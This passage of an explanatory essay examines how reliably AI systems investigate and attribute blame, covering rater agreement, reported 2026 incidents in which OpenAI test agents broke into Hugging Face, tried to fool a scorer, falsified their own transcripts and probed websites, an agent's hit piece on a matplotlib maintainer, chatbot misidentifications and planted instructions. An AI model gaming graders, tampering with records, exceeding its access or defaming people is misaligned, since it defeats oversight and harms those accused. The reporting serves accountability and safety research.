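One possible reason for these results is that ACH is meant to reduce confirmation bias, which many analysts don't have. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) notes that the British experiment found little sign of it in the first place. An AI investigator should still list alternatives and look for evidence that separates them. But it shouldn't choose a culprit by counting "inconsistent" marks, and a neatly completed grid is no reason to trust its conclusion.

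### Whether raters agree

Anyone training analysts, or models, to meet ODNI's standards first needs to be able to tell when a report meets them. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman had postgraduate students mark reports with a slightly simplified version of the official rating scale. They measured agreement with a coefficient that is near 0 when the marks reflect only differences between raters and 1 when the raters agree perfectly. The coefficient was 0.29 for groups of three who had only read the scale, and 0.61 for other students who had first spent 45 minutes marking a practice report together. But the second figure is based on only ten reports, and the uncertainty around it runs from no agreement to nearly 0.9.

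Practice helped raters agree on how well a report expressed uncertainty and considered alternatives. It did not clearly help them agree on how well a report separated information from judgments, and they still disagreed substantially about the description of sources and the quality of the logic. These last three criteria are among the most important for an accusation.

A larger experiment gave more precise results. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 people with experience of marking essays, and each of them marked the same 64 reports. Agreement was only 0.37 for a single rater, which the researchers class as poor. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen. This is roughly what one would expect if each mark were the report's true quality plus an independent error. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability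 of the average of k raters is then

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.37, the formula gives about 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend using at least three raters. In ODNI's own procedure, according to van Gelder, two people agree on a rating and a third checks it. Experienced government raters might do better than these newcomers, but the reports answered self-contained puzzles, and real intelligence reports are probably harder to rate.

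Averaging raters' marks can't remove a mistake that they share. Some of the fifteen raters complained that the scale encouraged them to tick boxes. One said of the standard on separating information from judgment, "I felt it rewarded just putting headings and separating information." If most raters reward headings, averaging their marks will only give a more reliable measure of the headings.

A standard that people can't mark consistently is a weak target for training. With a single rater, little more than a third of the variation in marks reflects differences between the reports. The share could be smaller in reinforcement learning, which often compares several attempts by one model at the same task, because those attempts may differ less than the 64 reports did. Random errors mostly slow training down, and developers can reduce them by averaging more marks. A shared bias toward headings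 is more dangerous, because training would teach the model to produce headings even when the statements under them were in the wrong place. Averaging marks from several copies of one grader model would not help, since the copies would probably have the same bias.

Van Gelder discusses two changes that could make the scale a better training target. Raters could start from full marks and subtract for specific faults, which may be easier than judging a report against a broad standard. They could also set minimum requirements, because a report with terrible logic can otherwise earn a high total from its marks on other criteria. For example, a rubric for the Norvane report could fail any version that identifies who sent the requests but cites only a record of who rented the server. Two raters would probably agree on that more often than on whether the report "properly" distinguishes information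 from judgments, but developers should measure agreement before training a model on their ratings.

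## AI-assisted investigations of the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced five days later that its models were responsible. Outside investigators therefore knew the source of the break-in, but they still had to establish what the agents had done and why, from more text than they could read.

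OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes at length how they used AI investigators and what went wrong.

### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. Many were millions of tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words). They also had 1.2 million entries from an unauthorized message board that about 1,200 agents used. Most entries were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were messages. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. At six hours a novel, one person would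 need about 30 working years to read them. The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits.

The researchers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. To find out whether the attackers had tried to deceive people, for example, they had Sol go through every transcript in pieces, list the entries that seemed to show deception, explain each one and rate its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the surrounding text, and wrote a report with the most noteworthy anecdotes. The researchers ran twelve such searches over the full set of transcripts, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The searches produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

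They couldn't read everything the agents had written either, and for three of the twelve searches they ran out of time to use much of it. They checked what they could by hand, but had to trust the agents on many points because a short extract from a transcript often made little sense without a lot of context. One model could flag a claim, another interpret it and a third write it up before any person saw it. Any of these steps could drop a qualification, for example by shortening "a server that Norvane was renting" to "Norvane".

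Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The investigating agents traced messages to whoever wrote and read them, sorted the messages by project, and estimated when each action took place. From this, the researchers learned that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that it had grown out of larger joint projects. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team had also begun using open-source models to reconstruct the break-in by the time OpenAI contacted them.

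Sol was itself under investigation, which limits how far readers can rely on the results. It ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model ran nearly all the rest. The researchers never noticed Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught it.

The other is OpenAI's influence on the report. The company set the dates that the investigation covered, could remove non-public information, and commented on drafts. The researchers took no payment apart from the credits, and they stand by their conclusions. But they admit that they worried the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and editing.

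### The errors that the researchers caught

One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Both are errors in findings, which someone with the data can correct.

A subtler error concerned intent. One attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and gave the change an innocuous description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode never made clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed the episode and suggested that the write-up might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". That board was the unauthorized message board, so the approval had come from other attackers.

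The earlier sections mostly warn against claiming intent on weak evidence, but in this case the evidence was good. The record contained both the malicious change and the false description of it, and few innocent explanations could account for both. By leaving out the deception, the analysis agent gave readers a false picture, even if every statement in its account was true. McMahon's imaginary tool made the opposite mistake by adding intent when it turned three facts about a suspect's driving into the word "evasively".

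Wijk and colleagues found that Sol would often uncritically adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They worried that this made their own impressions too charitable, and that it exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. One plausible cause is that a transcript consists largely of the agent's own reasoning, so a model that reads nothing else gets mostly the agent's side of events. If so, it might help to give the analysis agent the victim's records as well, or to have it write the victim's version of events before its own.

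The first search for deception also missed that some attackers had falsified entries in their own transcripts. A dedicated search later found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but it missed some cases the researchers already knew about. All the falsified entries they found were small, obvious tests. Even so, the attackers had been able to write to part of the evidence needed to check the findings.

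Some counts depended heavily on definitions. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and included some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. An investigator could therefore honestly report from the same data that a fifth of the agents wanted to tamper or that half did, so investigators who count intentions should state their definition beside the number.

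The researchers concluded that a reasonable human, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the errors and written substantially better calibrated reports. The three had spent days with the output and are well placed to judge this, but nobody wrote a human analysis of the same transcripts for comparison or scored either kind of report for calibration. The researchers also found that rewording their instructions to Sol improved its work somewhat. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was already rolling out a newer model, Astra.

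Albergotti treated the episode as a test of whether people can use AI to keep other AI in check, and concluded that the idea "came up short". He quoted Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The errors support some of that pessimism. But six days' work with one model is far too little evidence for the headline's claim that humans can't fight AI with AI, especially since the people who did the work think they would have learned much less without the model.

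### What they could measure

The researchers measured how well the analysis worked for some tasks. To estimate how much of the attackers' activity their transcripts covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent search for the action that wrote each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 messages, only the likely author for six, and nothing for one. From this, the researchers estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

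They tested the estimated times in a similar way. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the analysis agents estimated it from moments when an attacker happened to check the time. The researchers hid about 139,000 of these known times, one by one, and compared them with the estimates. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any.

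No such test existed for the anecdotes or the accounts of what attackers were trying to do. The report includes only the errors that somebody happened to catch, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. If the researchers caught five serious errors, the total in the thousand pages might have been six or sixty.

Estimating the error rate here would also require a random sample. Someone could draw 100 claims from the agents' analysis, mark each as a finding, an attribution or an intent claim, and have people check them against the transcripts. If eight were wrong, the error rate for the whole analysis would probably be between 4% and 15%. Separate rates for each kind of claim would be more useful, because the overall rate could be low even if the rate for intent claims were high, but they would need a larger sample. Checking each claim might take hours of reading.

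### How the motive changed

The researchers' most important correction concerned the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face. "Motive" here means the reasons the agents wrote down as they worked. This written reasoning is better evidence than most investigators get about a person's intentions, but it may leave out part of what drives a model's behavior.

In each ExploitGym task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, and submit it as proof. In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions, and that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation that day. Hugging Face's evidence seemed to confirm it. The company reported that the only customer assets the intruders had opened were five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and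 a related test, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The message board was evidence against this. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting it up, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so most of them had little need to steal answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check *how* they had obtained the flag. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked and so how to fool it. The researchers concluded that fooling the scorer seemed to be the main motive. The agents were mistaken, because OpenAI had not switched on any check of how they obtained the flag.

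The datasets that the intruders opened were therefore weak evidence of motive. An agent looking for either answers or clues about the scorer would open them, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations was close to 1. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could have described exactly what the intruders took and still been wrong about why they took it. The agents' earlier discovery about the flags distinguished the two explanations, because it was much more likely if they were after the scorer than if they were after the answers.

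"All evidence suggests" was a risky phrase to use in the first week of an investigation. It may have been true of the evidence OpenAI had looked at by then, but readers will assume that someone has looked at most of the evidence. A sentence such as "The intruders opened files of test solutions, and we think they wanted the answers" would have separated the finding from the guess, and only the guess would have needed correcting later.

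The outside researchers might have made a similar mistake if they had published early. OpenAI had selected their first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity and over-represented the attack itself. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. They could piece together the projects that had led to the attack only after they received a nearly complete set in mid-August. They had taken "PHASEONE" for the name of a stage in one of those projects, but the fuller set showed that it usually referred to one of the main organizers, an agent that had handed out hundreds of assignments.

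The newer account only partly replaces the older one. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer, but that other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting shared credentials. "The agents wanted to fool the scorer" is therefore true as a generalization about the 700 agents, though not of every one of them. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August still states that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions. This is compatible with either motive because it concerns what they expected to find there, but someone who read only that passage would probably accept the old explanation.

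Sol's tendency to interpret the agents' behavior charitably probably didn't produce the new explanation, since tricking a scorer is no more innocent than stealing answers. Its tendency to exaggerate how coordinated the agents were is more of a concern, because it would favor an elaborate plan over a simple theft. The discovery about the flags doesn't depend on Sol's interpretation, though. Anyone with the records can check that one agent extracted a real flag, compared it with the flag that the new method produced, and told the board that they matched.

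### Naming OpenAI from the outside

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSE wiki, a German-language site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The agents were using it to share answers to timed research questions. Whatever tools the four researchers used, their report, which has since become the basis of a benchmark for AI investigators, is a good example of an attribution made from public records. Their evidence for naming OpenAI, and for claiming that the company knew, included the following:

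- The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.
- Network addresses related to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. The agents had been posting almost daily, and they abruptly stopped on 22 June, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July.
- Thirty-three such addresses visited on 26 June alone.
- The posts began on 24 May, twelve days after the date OpenAI gives for its agents' first attempts to leave each other notes.

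The agents' statements that they came from OpenAI, together with the dates, made OpenAI a likely source. The statements could be false, since anyone can type such a claim and a model trained on another company's output may misstate who made it. But a hoaxer would have had little reason to write thousands of posts about obscure statistics on a site that hardly anyone read.

The visits are mainly evidence about what people at OpenAI knew, because the company's addresses belonged to whoever was reading the wiki, whereas Google's addresses in the OpenStreetMap case belonged to whoever was editing the map. The sudden stop one day after the first visit suggests that someone intervened, but it would look the same if a test had ended. The busiest day of visits came four days after the stop, so those visits can't have caused it.

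The four researchers worded these claims with varying strength. Readers will probably see the title first, then the page description, a short text that search engines and social media can show under a link.

| Claim | Title or page description | Body of the report |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were OpenAI's | "a new OpenAI agent message board"; "self-identifying as OpenAI agents" | "These appear to be internal OpenAI agents" |
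| People at OpenAI found the wiki | "OpenAI noticed" | "We believe OpenAI discovered the message board" |
| OpenAI stopped the activity | Not mentioned | "likely due to OpenAI intervention" |
| OpenAI did not disclose it | "said nothing" | OpenAI's and METR's final reports "do not explicitly mention the wiki" |
| These were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face | Not mentioned | "probably a distinct swarm" |

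The body is mostly careful and candid about gaps. The researchers point out that OpenAI holds the agents' internal reasoning, which would be much better evidence of motive. But the page description contains the two statements most damaging to the company, both without hedges. "Said nothing" sounds like a decision to conceal, but it is based on two reports about another incident that did not mention this one.

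Even in the body, some hedges are easy to lose. The researchers introduce a numbered list as their "best guess", but one of its items begins, "OpenAI found out about this." Anyone who copies only that item, as a journalist or a language model might, will present a guess as a flat accusation. If each item had its own hedge, the hedge would be copied too, though the list would be more repetitive.

"OpenAI noticed" also treats a company as a single person. OpenAI reports that around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the other message board, inside OpenAI's own systems. In early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not see how significant the agents' communication was. A team can notice something that the people in charge don't hear about or don't understand, and the visits to the wiki can't show which of them knew. An investigator could instead write that someone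 using an OpenAI address opened the wiki on 21 June.

News reports changed the account further. The headline of TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) goes on to say that this happened without the company's knowledge, almost the opposite of "OpenAI noticed". Both can be true, since the agents seem to have posted for about a month before the first visit, but someone who saw only the headlines would not know that. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described what was "likely" a test of hacking ability. Even with that hedge, the purpose was wrong, because the researchers had described a web-research task and were unsure whether it was part of a test or of training.

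### What OpenAI confirmed

An OpenAI spokesperson at first declined to tell TechCrunch whether the agents were the company's or when it had learned of them, and complained that OpenAI had not had a chance to review the findings before publication. OpenAI later confirmed publicly that the agents were its own, as Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) note in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. A specific question to OpenAI about the visits on 21 June, before the wiki report was published, would have given the company a chance to correct the claim that was hardest to check from outside, although it might have refused to answer.

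OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, but that doesn't verify the page description's claim that the company knew about them and kept quiet. Similarly, in the Norvane case, an admission that an employee had changed the 41 entries wouldn't show whether any manager knew.

One correct guess does not show how often such guesses are right, since even an investigator who is only 60% sure will be right more often than not. Judging the method would require a list of all the attributions investigators have made this way, including the wrong ones, and no such list exists. Counting only the solved cases would be misleading, because those tend to be the ones where the company admits involvement. Cases where the company denies it may never be settled, because a wrongly named company will deny involvement and a guilty one might too.

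### Linked, unlinked and unknown

Later reports had to decide which other incidents involved the same agents. In their report for Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI systems, Cable and colleagues searched the public records of a service that scans web pages. They found three attempts to hack websites that publish data, and linked two of them to the agents that had used the wiki:

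| Target | Dates in 2026 | Evidence of success | Linked to the wiki agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | None found | No |
| Data USA, a statistics site | 28 May | None found | Yes |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | None found | Yes |

Cable and colleagues wrote that "some" of the three attempts were linked to OpenAI, citing shared targets, tactics and timing. They did not attribute all three to OpenAI, even though the third looked similar and took place within days of one of the others. They also noted that the public records were incomplete, so they could not rule out successful attempts elsewhere. This caveat was prudent, because on the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. Cable and colleagues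 thought it likely that this overlapped with what they had found.

The grounds for linking the incidents are reasonable but not equally strong. Agents from different companies might share targets if they were working on the same questions, and might share tactics if they faced the same obstacles. A match in timing is harder to explain if the incidents are unrelated. On 21 June, during the attempt on the Australian institute, an agent on the wiki was asking for the institute's prescription data.

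They also separated older activity by how sure they were of it, marking evidence on their timeline as "higher confidence" or "moderate confidence". They trace agents' use of the scanning service to 6 March 2026, and describe similar requests from November 2025 as weaker evidence because they are less sure that the same agents made them. Without that explanation, "moderate confidence" could refer to whether an agent made the requests at all, whether it was one of the same agents, or whether it was OpenAI's, and each of these claims depends on the one before. They write that the evidence is consistent with agents having learned the behavior in training but does not prove it.

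In October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page published two further cases with the note "Model and operator unknown". One concerned searches of historical newspapers and the other a question from a well-known AI test. The volunteers described what had happened but did not say who was responsible, although so many recent incidents had involved OpenAI that readers might well have accepted its name. Because they abstained only on attribution, readers still get the findings, and anyone who later discovers who was responsible can use them.

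Investigators should also distinguish a model from its operator. Another October entry names MiniMax M3, GLM 5 and Grok 4.5 among the models involved in some attempts to get past website restrictions during runs of public benchmarks. Anyone with access to a model can run a benchmark on it, so naming Grok is not an accusation against the company that makes it. The entry also shows that agents running on several companies' models make such attempts, so the behavior alone is weak evidence of which model was used.

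*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48-hour review of public data by Asymmetric Security, a company that investigates cyber incidents. The review covered what the investigators call "reported rogue OpenAI agent activity" between March and September. They report successful access to staging sites, which are test versions of websites, where all the data was public as far as they knew. In other cases, including one involving the US Department of Education, they found attempts but no sign that these had worked. Some records were missing, so they could not rule out access to sensitive data from public information alone.

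Majid and colleagues' account of who did it is looser. The opening relies on earlier reports for OpenAI's responsibility, then attributes a long list of probes, on sites from the Mayo Clinic to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, to "the agents". OpenAI had confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own, but Cable and colleagues had linked only some of the other activity to those agents. A reader of the opening would probably conclude that OpenAI's agents were behind every probe on the list, which may be true. But a single "reported" at the top is the only hedge for many attributions supported by different evidence. A column like the last one in the table above would have shown which probes had a link to the confirmed agents.

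### An AI-generated incident summary

The OECD runs a public database of AI incidents, and a language model writes at least some of the summaries. The OECD's entry on the wiki, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the events to "spring 2024", although they began in late May 2026. The error is easy to check, but it could lead anyone counting incidents by year to conclude that agents could already do such things in 2024.

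The summary also presents a belief about what OpenAI knew as fact. The four researchers had written that they *believed* OpenAI had discovered the message board, but in the summary OpenAI "was aware for weeks but did not disclose the incident". The attribution is more cautious, with the agents described only as "linked to OpenAI". So the model, or one of the articles it drew on, kept cautious wording for the claim that OpenAI later confirmed but dropped it from the one that was harder to establish. A second AI-generated paragraph lists the "disruption of a virtual community" among the harms, which is an overstatement for a wiki that had seen about two human edits a year.

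It's hard to tell where the hedge was dropped. The wiki report's page description had already stated the claim without it, and the database draws on news articles, so the model may have repeated an overclaim that people had made. One entry also can't show how often the database's summaries contain such errors. The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organization's official views. But a label on a whole paragraph doesn't help readers find the wrong year, and someone who copies the sentence about OpenAI into a report will probably omit the label.

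## Cases in which AI systems accused people wrongly

AI systems have also accused private individuals, who have a much harder time correcting the record than OpenAI does. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to speed up some of the library's code. Shambaugh rejected it, saying the task was for human contributors. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name.

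### True records and an imagined motive

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), another post on the agent's blog, lists the commands the agent used to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. According to the post, matplotlib had accepted at least seven of Shambaugh's own performance improvements. One was a 25% speedup, whereas the agent put its own improvement at 36%. Anyone can check these findings on GitHub.

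The agent then made claims about why Shambaugh had closed the request. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, quotes its claims that the agent's work "threatened him", that he was protecting "his little fiefdom", and that this was "insecurity, plain and simple". A list of code contributions can't establish any of these motives. He says the agent also presented invented details as truth.

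Matplotlib already had a policy that a person who understands the change must take responsibility for any new code. Shambaugh wrote in a follow-up post that he had found this improvement himself, measured its effect and written it up as an exercise for beginners, which took him longer than making the change would have. An insecure maintainer and one following the policy would both have closed the request, so the closure is little evidence for either explanation. But a maintainer who guarded such work jealously would hardly have set it aside for newcomers. Shambaugh has an obvious interest in this account, though much of it is on the public record.

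*Two Hours of War* also reports the speedup but leaves out an earlier failure that didn't suit the agent's story. The day before, in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent had described how its first version mechanically replaced 52 pieces of code and failed the project's automatic checks. It then cut the change to nine replacements, which passed. The failure wasn't why Shambaugh closed the request, but knowing about it would have helped readers see why maintainers want a person who understands the code.

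Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

### Who was behind the agent

Shambaugh then had to investigate the agent, and he was much more careful about its operator than the agent had been about him. He reports in his third post that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The schedule is good evidence that software was doing the posting, but a person could have sent the software an order at any point in those 59 hours.

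Shambaugh asked whoever ran the agent to prove it by posting a unique code on one of its accounts. Six days after the attack, someone anonymously came forward and posted on the agent's blog, which showed that they had access to it but not who they were. They called the agent a social experiment and said they mostly left it alone, giving replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. In Shambaugh's copy of the denial, one line reads "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. An AI investigator would misreport the denial as a confession if it took that line literally, and would hide the problem from readers if it silently corrected it.

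The operator also shared the file of instructions that defined the agent's personality. Its instructions were to have strong opinions, to "stop hedging" and not to back down when the agent was right. If the file is genuine, following it would probably lead an agent to overclaim. The agent could edit the file, so outsiders can't be sure who wrote each line.

Shambaugh set out three explanations, with the evidence for each. He put 75% on the agent writing the attack without direction, 20% on the operator ordering or approving it, and 5% on a human pretending to be an AI. He had found clues to the operator's location and demographic, but withheld them because he didn't want a witch hunt. His account never names the operator, and the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry lists the underlying model as unidentified. The operator had switched among several models from different companies, so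 even they might struggle to say which one wrote the attack.

### Wrong names after attacks

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk as he spoke at a Utah university in September 2025. Before the authorities had named a suspect, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, who the killer was. NDTV reported that Grok named Michael Mallinson, described him as a registered Democrat in Utah, and credited CNN and the New York Times. Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that the claim had come from an account impersonating a Reno television station. Mallinson learned of the accusation when his daughter called in a panic and told him to delete his social media accounts, according to ABC6's *Assassination of Charlie Kirk prompts flood of false and misleading claims online*.

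CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, but by then the wrong man's name and face had spread widely on X. CBS also found an error by Google's AI Overview, which puts an AI-written summary above search results. A search for Hunter Kozak, the last person to ask Kirk a question, produced a summary that called him the person of interest the FBI was looking for. Google said its system might have misread web pages or missed some context. The system may have confused two people who appeared in the same news stories.

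In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah event on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun from one of them. Information Age reported that Grok, when asked about this, credited an "Edward Crabtree", who does not exist. Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online* found the same name in posts on X and Facebook, so Grok may have taken it from those posts.

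Grok also misdescribed genuine footage. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, a report from the news agency AFP, says Grok mistook the video of the struggle for an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. It said another scene was from a cyclone, and withdrew that claim only when a user pressed it to look again. Its worst error was to say that an authentic photograph of a survivor with blood on his face was staged or fake. People who were accusing the man of faking his injuries shared this mistaken finding as evidence that he intended to deceive.

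Users can also ask an AI system for something the evidence doesn't contain. In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. Grok appears to have responded with an image of an unmasked face. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent involved in shooting* (2026) cites experts who warn that such tools invent facial details. The video did not show what was under the mask, so any face Grok drew there had to be a guess. Social media users speculated that the agent was named Steve Grove. PolitiFact reported that a man of that name told a newspaper he had been at his shop in Springfield or at home that day, and that Meta removed his Facebook account. The Minnesota Star Tribune, whose chief executive is a different Steve Grove, had to announce that the agent had no known affiliation with the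 paper.

### What courts have said

People who lose money or reputation to such errors have begun to sue. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The judge held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make mistakes, and the journalist had good reason to doubt the summary and soon established that it was false. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault or that the summary had harmed him.

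A Munich court was much stricter about disclaimers. Searches for the name of a German publisher or its subsidiary with the word "scam" had produced a Google AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious practices. English defamation law would probably treat that as an allegation of guilt. The court found that Google's system had confused the publishers with other firms. PPC Land reports that a search in February 2026, after the publishers had sent Google a formal warning, still returned much the same answer.

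Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the summary was a self-contained statement and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle. The ruling of 28 May 2026 held Google directly liable, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said the case concerned narrow, specific errors and that it would appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*.

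The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Georgia judge considered one skeptical journalist, while the Munich judges considered anyone who might search for the publishers. Both rulings suggest that a general warning protects a company best when the reader has reason to doubt the specific answer.

Other American plaintiffs have had evidence of harm that Walters lacked. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over AI-generated text that falsely claimed the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. According to PPC Land, the contractor began to investigate after customers canceled contracts. PPC Land also counted at least six American defamation suits over AI output in two years. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.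 Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on political bias, so the case set no precedent. In October he sued Google over false AI-generated allegations, including sexual assault.

### Which errors a citation check would catch

The obvious safeguard is to open each source that a report cites and see whether it supports the claim. How well this works depends on how the error arose:

| Mechanism | Example | Would checking the cited sources catch it? |
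|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | The embezzlement claim about Walters | Yes, because the lawsuit does not mention him |
| Confusion of similar parties | The Munich publishers | Only if the checker confirms that the source is about the same company |
| True facts joined by an unsupported inference | The attack on Shambaugh | No, because the contribution records are real |
| Repetition of a rumor | Mallinson as Kirk's killer | Yes if the report credits CNN, but no if it credits the account that made the claim |
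| Planted instructions | A web page with hidden orders to the model | Usually not |

Invented facts are the easiest to catch, but someone has to check for them. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack on Shambaugh in an article that quoted sentences he had never written. He suspects that his blog's block on AI scrapers stopped a chatbot from reading his post, and that the chatbot made up plausible quotations instead. 404 Media reported that Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. Anyone who compared them with the blog would have found the problem in a minute.

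Checking cited sources is useless when an invented claim is presented as first-hand knowledge. In October 2026, Anthropic and the Philadelphia police said that a Claude model had posed as someone with information about an unsolved homicide and submitted a fake tip (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*). A tip like that cites no sources, so detectives would have to investigate the tipster.

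Unsupported inferences are more troublesome for an AI investigator, because good citations make them more convincing. A checker could confirm every record in the case against Shambaugh and then believe the unsupported inferences too. The checker would have to treat "he felt threatened" as a separate claim and ask what evidence supports it. The checker would also have to look for omitted facts, such as the policy on AI contributions. METR's analysis agents made a similar error when they left out an attacker's deception.

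Planted instructions work because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one stream of text. Someone could hide a line on a web page telling any AI that reads it to blame Norvane, and a model might obey. The page could still be accurate on the point the report cites it for. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of AI agents with email accounts and access to a chat server, notes that there is little evidence about which failures emerge when agents run continuously among people and other agents.

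Shambaugh's case is a milder example, in which planted text may have stopped an investigation. When he asked chatbots to research what had happened, their safety filters often ended the conversation, which he credited to AI companies' self-regulation. Kim Bruning, a commenter on his post, had another explanation for Claude's refusals. People had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a string of characters that makes Claude refuse to continue, along with many attempts to plant instructions. If Bruning is right, Shambaugh was wrong to credit company policy for Claude's refusals, since strangers had caused them.

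### Errors that make the news

These cases don't show how often AI systems accuse people wrongly, because reporters cover false accusations but not correct answers such as "The police haven't named a suspect." Suppose one system wrongly names a culprit in 1 of every 100 answers and another in 1 of every 100,000, but people use the second a thousand times as much. Both would produce the same number of errors for reporters to find. Google's statement that the vast majority of its answers about Kirk's death were accurate could well be true, but it doesn't give the error rate for answers that accuse someone.

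News reports are also a poor way to compare systems. Grok appears in reports on all three shootings described here partly because it answers in public, where journalists can search its posts. If a chatbot made the same mistake in a private conversation, it might mislead one person and the mistake might never be discovered. Wolf River learned of its problem only because customers explained why they were leaving.

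A developer who tested a model only on cases like these would reward it for never naming anyone. The test would also need questions where a name is supported and refusing to give it would be a mistake, such as who was in custody for Kirk's killing after Utah's governor announced that police were holding Tyler Robinson.

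## Experiments on whether models' wording matches their evidence

News reports of false accusations can't provide an error rate, but experiments can, because researchers choose the questions and know the answers. Most of these experiments measure one of three gaps:

- between the confidence a model states and how often it is right
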